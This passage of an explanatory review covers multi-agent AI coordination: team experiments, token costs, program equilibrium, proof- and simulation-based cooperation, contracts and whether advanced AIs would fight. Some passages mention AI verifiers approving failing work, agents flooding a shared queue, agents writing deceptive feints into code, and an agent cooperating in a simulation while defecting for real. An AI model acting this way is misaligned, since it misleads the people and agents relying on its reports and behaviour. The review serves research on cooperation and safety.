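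Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes to test remedies. Of the failed Opus 5 episodes, 46% succeeded when rerun without any change, so chance plays a large part. The success rate was barely higher, at 47%, when only a lead could place the order, but it rose to 73% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Written house rules telling agents to wait for everyone and to ask before changing another person's items were less effective. Over 90% of harmful changes to other people's items still came before any message from that person's agent.

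### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's August 2026 study included three more experiments on how agents share information and work. One tested whether groups of four agents could pool facts to choose between two options. Suppose all four know the same two good points about candidate X, and each also knows a different good point about candidate Y. X looks better to each agent alone, but together they know four good points about Y and only two about X. If each agent reported its point about Y, the group would correctly choose Y.

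A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models were right 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Anthropic compares this to human groups, in which people often don't mention what only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree.

In another experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository, which stores a program's files. Agents proposed changes, which had to be merged into the main version. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but the teams merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked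 on the same files and still merged most of their changes. All the games were bad. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Some of the collisions happened because similar agents made the same choice, like the two radios that both switch channels. In an early version, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The job-queue experiment added a reason to compete. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent could hope to get ahead by asking more often, but when they all did, they flooded the system. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though the agents would have to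 be willing to follow them.

### When a team beats a single agent

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game where, for example, miners had to supply a smelter before smiths could forge swords. Each team had a common goal, so conflicts of interest couldn't explain its failures. The agents had different skills and could coordinate only by chat. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of tasks. All the models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger agents may do much better.

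The researchers also compared different arrangements of Gemini 3 Flash:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One agent with every role | 29% |
| Team without communication | 23% |
| Team without communication, following a plan written by people | 18% |
| Team with chat | 52% |
| Team with chat and one agent that sees every message and directs the others | 60% |

Communication mattered far more here than in the clinic, where agents could read each other's notes even without talking. Without communication, agents here couldn't tell whether a teammate had finished a step, or change the plan if the teammate hadn't. Judging by the figures, most of these comparisons used only about 35 tasks, so the team probably completed only about two fewer tasks because of the written plan.

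More messages didn't mean better results. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and completed 36% of tasks, while Gemini sent 11. The most common fault in Gemini's messages was out-of-date information, as in a request for sticks to make a staff that the wizard had already finished. Shu and colleagues report that fewer than a third of Gemini's actions contributed to success, but their measure counts everything an agent does in a failed task as wasted. In the tasks Gemini completed, 61% of its actions contributed.

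*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software and data tasks among three agents with different permissions. A planner read the full requirements, an executor did the work from a short summary and the planner's messages, and a verifier decided whether the result was acceptable. Only about a fifth of the critical details in the planner's messages appeared in the executor's work, although this count missed any that the executor had reworded. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. In a comparison using Gemini 3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

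On average, these Gemini teams did about as well as one agent with full access. They scored 16 points higher than the single agent on the 20% of tasks where it scored lowest, and 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where it scored highest. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers used the same single-agent scores both to sort the tasks and to compare with the teams. A task where the single agent was unlucky would fall into the lowest group and make the team look better by comparison.

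### The cost in tokens

Teams use many more tokens than single agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for different things at the same time. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. The multi-agent system scored 90% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test of research questions. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task in which different agents can look up different companies.

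Some of that advantage may come from using more computation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave single agents and teams the same amount. Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate parts. On planning tasks where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. *MECoBench* (2026) found a similar difference in simulated physical environments. A second agent helped most models with tasks that agents could do in parallel, and success was generally lower on sequential tasks.

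A task is more likely to fail when agents depend on each other's work. If each handover has a 95% chance of passing on everything the next agent needs, the chance that all 20 handovers in a task succeed is only 36%. If 20 agents instead search separately and one fails, a twentieth of the results are lost.

Anthropic's August study included a task of the second kind, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a forum. Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about 100,000 per flaw. Agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, about 310,000 per flaw, but they had searched only the core parts of each project. Within those parts, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so coordination had little effect on efficiency there, and an agent that overlooked something didn't spoil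 another's work.

The number of possible conversations also grows faster than the team. Four agents form 6 pairs and sixteen form 120, while a lead agent directing sixteen others needs only 16 channels. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use doesn't rise in proportion to the size of a software team, and that structured coordination can limit the overhead. In *Worse Together*, running 74 scenarios once under every arrangement took 5.4 billion tokens. Peer-to-peer teams of Opus 5 used about 3.4 billion of these and still did worse than the coordinator.

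### Theoretical limits and learned habits

These failures point mainly to how developers had trained and instructed the agents, because the tasks are far from the worst cases in the theory of finding equilibria or reaching agreement. In the clinic, adding three instructions more than closed the gap between the team and the coordinator, which wouldn't have happened if a fundamental limit on computation or messages had caused it. In the budget scenario, the four requests take up less than a page, and a good plan needs only a little arithmetic. Groups that failed to pool their facts needed to exchange only a few short messages.

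Other failures fit the theory better. An agent placing a group order can't tell from silence whether nobody objects or an objection is still on its way, which is the problem of uncertain delays. Making the agent read its messages first removes some of that uncertainty. The flooded job queue resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and better communication alone wouldn't remove the temptation to send extra requests. The merge queue combines both explanations. The agents had several workable orders and no agreed way to choose among them, as in the folk theorem. A published order of priority solved this for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an explicit instruction to give way.

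Similar failures may be harder to prevent elsewhere. Paliskara and colleagues designed the instructions after studying what went wrong, and tested them in the same environments. People who set up a new team would have to anticipate its problems, and agents that meet by chance may have no shared instructions or leader.

Training may offer a more general solution. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train models to divide up work and resolve conflicts themselves, replacing hand-written roles and rules. Results from Anthropic's newer models are encouraging, although in the game-building experiment the more powerful Mythos Preview shared files less than Sonnet 5 did.

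## Reading each other's code and making commitments

Agents that meet by chance, with no leader and no shared instructions, still have to decide whether to trust each other. Unlike people, software agents can show each other the code that makes their decisions. If agent A could read in agent B's code that B will cooperate, A wouldn't have to guess B's intentions from its past behaviour or wait for a confirmation that might get lost.

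### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each agent submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs such that neither agent could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both agents submit it, each gets 3. If only one agent submits it, the other faces a defector and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the agents play only once and so cannot punish defection later.

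Programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives both agents more than their floor, as the folk theorem allows in repeated games. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one agent that always cooperates and another that cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first would average 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first agent accepts this because it would otherwise get 1. Agents that can read each other's code therefore still need a way to choose among many possible deals.

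Checking for an identical program is also fragile, because an extra space or a different programming language is enough to make two well-meaning agents defect. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and thinks the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

A program would do better to respond to what the other program does than to how it is written. A's program could run B's program and copy whatever it does, but if B's program does the same, both get stuck in the endless regress described earlier.

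### Cooperation by proof

A program can reason about another program without running it. FairBot, for example, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate.

It seems that two FairBots should defect, since each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument goes as follows:

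1. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P is true. This follows from their code.
2. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then P is true." Logicians have a standard way to construct sentences that refer to themselves like this.
3. Suppose S has a proof. Combining that proof with the fact that S has one gives a proof of P. By step 1, P is then true.
4. Step 3 shows that if S has a proof, then P is true. But that is exactly what S claims, so steps 1 to 3 are a proof of S.
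5. Since S has a proof, step 3 applies and P is true. The whole argument is a proof of P, which both programs can find.

Neither program has to wait for the other to finish, because the proof is about what their code will do. Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues published the original version in 2014. Critch objected in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that it didn't describe real programs. No program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so a real FairBot has to stop searching at some point. Step 1 might then fail, because the only proof of P might be too long to find.

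In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) solved this problem for a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. The proof has to mention k, but the number of digits in k grows much more slowly than k itself. A limit of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write. The rest of the argument adds little length, so once k is large enough, the whole proof fits within the limit and both programs cooperate. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and none had answered correctly with a valid argument.

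The theorem also covers different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. This makes the method much more robust than checking for identical code.

However, the same argument can produce a bad outcome. Suppose each program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. This rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, but replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the five steps gives a proof that both defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out how each pair in a set of eight programs, including these two kinds, behaves when all have the same limit on proof length. Designers therefore have to choose carefully which statement an agent tries to prove.

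### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) repairs the endless simulation with a small amount of chance. The program works like this:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this one and copy its action.

When two such programs meet, each run has a probability e of being the last. The program in the last run cooperates, and every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both agents cooperate. If e is 0.05, the chain averages 20 runs, including the first.

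An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates outright and 1 when it copies the defection, for an average of

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

which is much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. An opponent can also defect only occasionally, at random. It gains 2 each time it defects, but a simulation is almost as likely to catch it defecting, which costs it 3. This doesn't pay as long as 2 is at most 3(1 − e), so e can be at most one third. Generous tit-for-tat has the same limit for the same reason. Oesterheld's program is in effect a version of tit-for-tat that plays the earlier rounds in simulation.

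| Chance of cooperating outright (e) | Average number of runs | Payoff of a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.80 |
| One third | 3 | 2.33 |

Two agents can therefore keep the number of simulations low and still deter defection, but the actual number varies a lot. With e at 0.05 and a limit of 20 runs, the chain would exceed the limit 36% of the time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that any agent with limited resources may use them up before it reaches a conclusion about its opponent, whatever method it uses.

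Simulation is harder with three agents, because each has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. If each program has a 5% chance of acting without simulating the others (e = 0.05), new simulations usually start faster than old ones end, and the process has about a 5% chance of ever finishing. If the programs share a sequence of random numbers, they can all stop at the same depth. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves a folk theorem for programs with shared randomness and shows that without it, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can.

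In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study agents who watch a simulation of their own situation together before acting. The simulated agents first watch another simulation, and so on, and each simulation has a small chance of failing. They prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game infinitely many times, so a single meeting can support the same cooperation as a long relationship.

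*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that use proofs can cooperate with programs that use simulation. Oesterheld's simulation-based program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so a proof-based opponent can prove that if it cooperates, Oesterheld's program will too.

Both methods also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting against it would earn 5. Oesterheld isn't sure this is a flaw. The other agent's designer may have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with agents that don't exploit the first. An agent that defects against the first program would then risk facing the second and losing its cooperation.

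### From model programs to working agents

In a program game, the rules guarantee that each agent runs the code it has shown. Outside the game, B could show A the code for FairBot and run a program that defects. If A believes that the code is genuine with probability v, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3v and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating makes sense only if v is at least one third. But if A would get −10 instead of 0 when it cooperates and the code is fake, v has to be at least about 85%. A selfish B will swap the code if it can do so without being caught, because it then gets 5 instead of 3.

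Cryptography can help agents commit to a program, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) warns that these methods bring their own security and integrity risks. Even genuine code may not be enough to predict an AI agent's behaviour, which also depends on its instructions, memory and tools, and someone might change any of these after the inspection.

The code of a language model consists mostly of numbers learned in training, which are very hard to interpret. Oesterheld asks which programs anyone can prove things about, and treats the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that simulation also works on programs that are hard to interpret. But it works only if the simulated agent behaves as it would in reality. An agent that can check a clock or look something up online may realise that it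 is in a simulation, cooperate there, and defect in the real interaction.

Searching for proofs can also be extremely slow. Critch's theorem limits the length of the proofs but not the time needed to find them. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, so trying them all is infeasible. B could make the search unnecessary by supplying the proof along with its code, since checking a proof is usually much faster than finding it.

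Agents may not need proofs if they can understand each other's code well enough to predict what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and class names, and 84% when they had replaced every name with meaningless text. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict.

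Current models are much stronger, so these figures probably underestimate what agents can now do. But the task was also easier than a real program game, because the partner was fixed and nobody had written the strategies to mislead a reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs, read each other's previous versions and revise their own. Only agents instructed to deceive wrote feints into their code, and they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, since honest agents could at least read the code meant to fool them.

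### Similarity scores instead of code

An agent could also learn something about its partner without seeing its code. As described earlier, several language models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player is very similar to them. Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from models' answers to sets of questions and had the models play each other.

The results depended heavily on the measure of similarity. When the score was two models' rate of agreement on moral questions, they achieved about 73% of the possible gains from cooperation. When it was their rate of agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, they achieved about 2%, because they gave different answers and so had low similarity scores. But when each model judged similarity by reading the other's answers and explanations on the same exam, they achieved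 62%.

The models tended to judge another model's reasoning as similar to their own, even though they hadn't become any more alike. An agent could therefore exploit a partner just by writing explanations that sounded familiar.

### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also commit through an outside institution that enforces their promises, for example by signing a contract. Suppose the contract requires an agent that defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma to pay the cooperator 3. A then gets 3 from cooperating, whatever B does, and at most 2 from defecting. Cooperating is now A's best choice even if A knows nothing about B.

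Another option is a mediator that acts for any agent that asks it to. It cooperates if both agents delegate to it and defects if only one does. Delegating is therefore safe, and an agent that refuses gets at most 1 if the other has delegated. This works like the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, except that the agents don't have to write matching code.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared such mechanisms in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. They used six model configurations, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The agents proposed their own contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieved:

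| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, own history only | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models die out. When there is a contract, a mediator or repeated play, the models that die out are those that handle the mechanism badly, such as the older GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have earned it more.

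Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium if agents are patient enough and have enough information. The large differences in the first column therefore reflect how well the models used the mechanisms. Giving agents more information about their partners' histories made cooperation less common, so more transparency doesn't always help agents that struggle to interpret what they see.

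Kundu and colleagues ranked similarity scores based on moral questions just above mediators. This is only a rough comparison, because they used different models from those in *CoopEval* and tested only the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which *CoopEval*'s models did best. *CoopEval* also assumes that contracts and mediators are perfectly reliable, and it leaves code-reading to future work. No comparison yet shows how transparency performs against an enforceable contract.

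### Private information

Some agents have good reasons to keep their code secret, since it may reveal a weakness that a rival could attack or the lowest offer the agent would accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that earlier research on program equilibrium neglected private information.

Sometimes agents reveal private information once they are able to prove it. In the earlier example of disputed land, A didn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30, and B would say 10 in either case. If B's cost was 10 and B could prove it, B would do so to get a better offer. A could then conclude that the cost was 30 if B offered no proof. A would know what to offer in either case, and B would have no reason to fight.

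This fails if the proof would reveal too much, as it would have for Japan in 1904. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which B reveals the information only if A has committed not to use it against B. The agents could also send copies of themselves to inspect each other in isolation and report only what is needed for a deal. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, agents that can do this always have an equilibrium without wasteful conflict. But A may not be able to make its commitment believable, and it may not be possible to ensure that the copies report nothing else.

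### Commitments made too early

The power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each commits to demanding either 40 or 60 before seeing the other's commitment. If both demand 60, they fight and get 10 each. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will demand 40, demanding 60 has an expected payoff of

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45,

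compared with a sure 40 from the modest demand. If B thinks the same about A, both demand 60 and end up with 10. Both may be perfectly able to read and keep commitments, but they made theirs too soon.

Waiting to read the other agent's commitment can leave an agent with the smaller share. If B has already committed to demanding 60 out of 100, the best A can do is demand 40. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what it is committing to. Researchers call this the commitment races problem.

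Agents could agree in advance on a less destructive way to resolve incompatible demands. But if arbitration gave each of them 30 instead of 10, demanding 60 would be the better choice whenever the chance of facing a modest opponent was above one third, down from 60%. Clashes would do less damage but might happen more often. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied safe Pareto improvements, which are restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed to leave no party worse off.

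### Would advanced AIs still fight?

Researchers disagree about whether future AI systems would use these methods to avoid conflict. Optimists argue that conflict wastes resources, so very capable agents should find a settlement they all prefer. The agents could inspect copies of each other to resolve doubts about strength and intentions. They could also make a treaty binding by jointly building a new AI whose goal is to carry it out, which some call a value handshake. Together, these two steps would address both of Fearon's main causes of war.

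Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, accepts that these abilities would help but gives several conditions under which they wouldn't prevent costly conflict between AGIs, meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities:

- **Competition:** making an agent more transparent may take time and resources, and an agent that stops to do it could fall dangerously behind its rivals.
- **The order in which abilities arrive:** AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors.
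- **Computation:** the only way to learn how willing a complex agent is to fight may be to run expensive simulations of it, and it may be impossible to verify that the agent has disclosed everything relevant.
- **Incompatible commitments:** agents may bind themselves to conflicting demands, however credible and transparent they are.
- **Preferences:** an agent may be spiteful or so unforgiving that it doesn't mind the cost of fighting.

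Clifton also warns that partial progress could make matters worse. For example, agents that become better at making credible commitments may use them to make threats. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* makes the related argument that information failures and commitment problems are both especially likely in conflicts between AI and people, because AI systems are hard to interpret and their power may grow suddenly.

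The optimists have a strong case about agents that already have all these abilities, and Clifton's objections about competition and timing don't apply to such agents. But the objections do apply to the period before agents gain these abilities, when a conflict could do lasting harm. Even afterwards, agents could still make incompatible commitments, unless they had learned to delay committing until they could coordinate their demands.

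Greater capability doesn't clearly solve the computational problem, because the other agent becomes more capable too. If A predicts B by simulating it, A needs at least as much computing power as B uses to decide, even if both become a thousand times faster. Searching for proofs about B's behavior may scale even less well. For agents with different programs, Critch's theorem assumes that the permitted proof length grows faster than the length of the opponent's code, and the time needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with proof length.

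An agent's decisions about a treaty don't have to be as complicated as the rest of its thinking, though. B could put its commitment in a small, simple program with the power to block any action that breaks the agreement. A would then need to understand only that program and check that B couldn't get around it. This would let B become more capable without becoming harder to trust. However, recognising every action that breaks an agreement may require a sophisticated agent. For example, it is much easier to write a simple program that enforces a ban on copying a particular file than one that enforces a promise not to undermine the other agent's interests.
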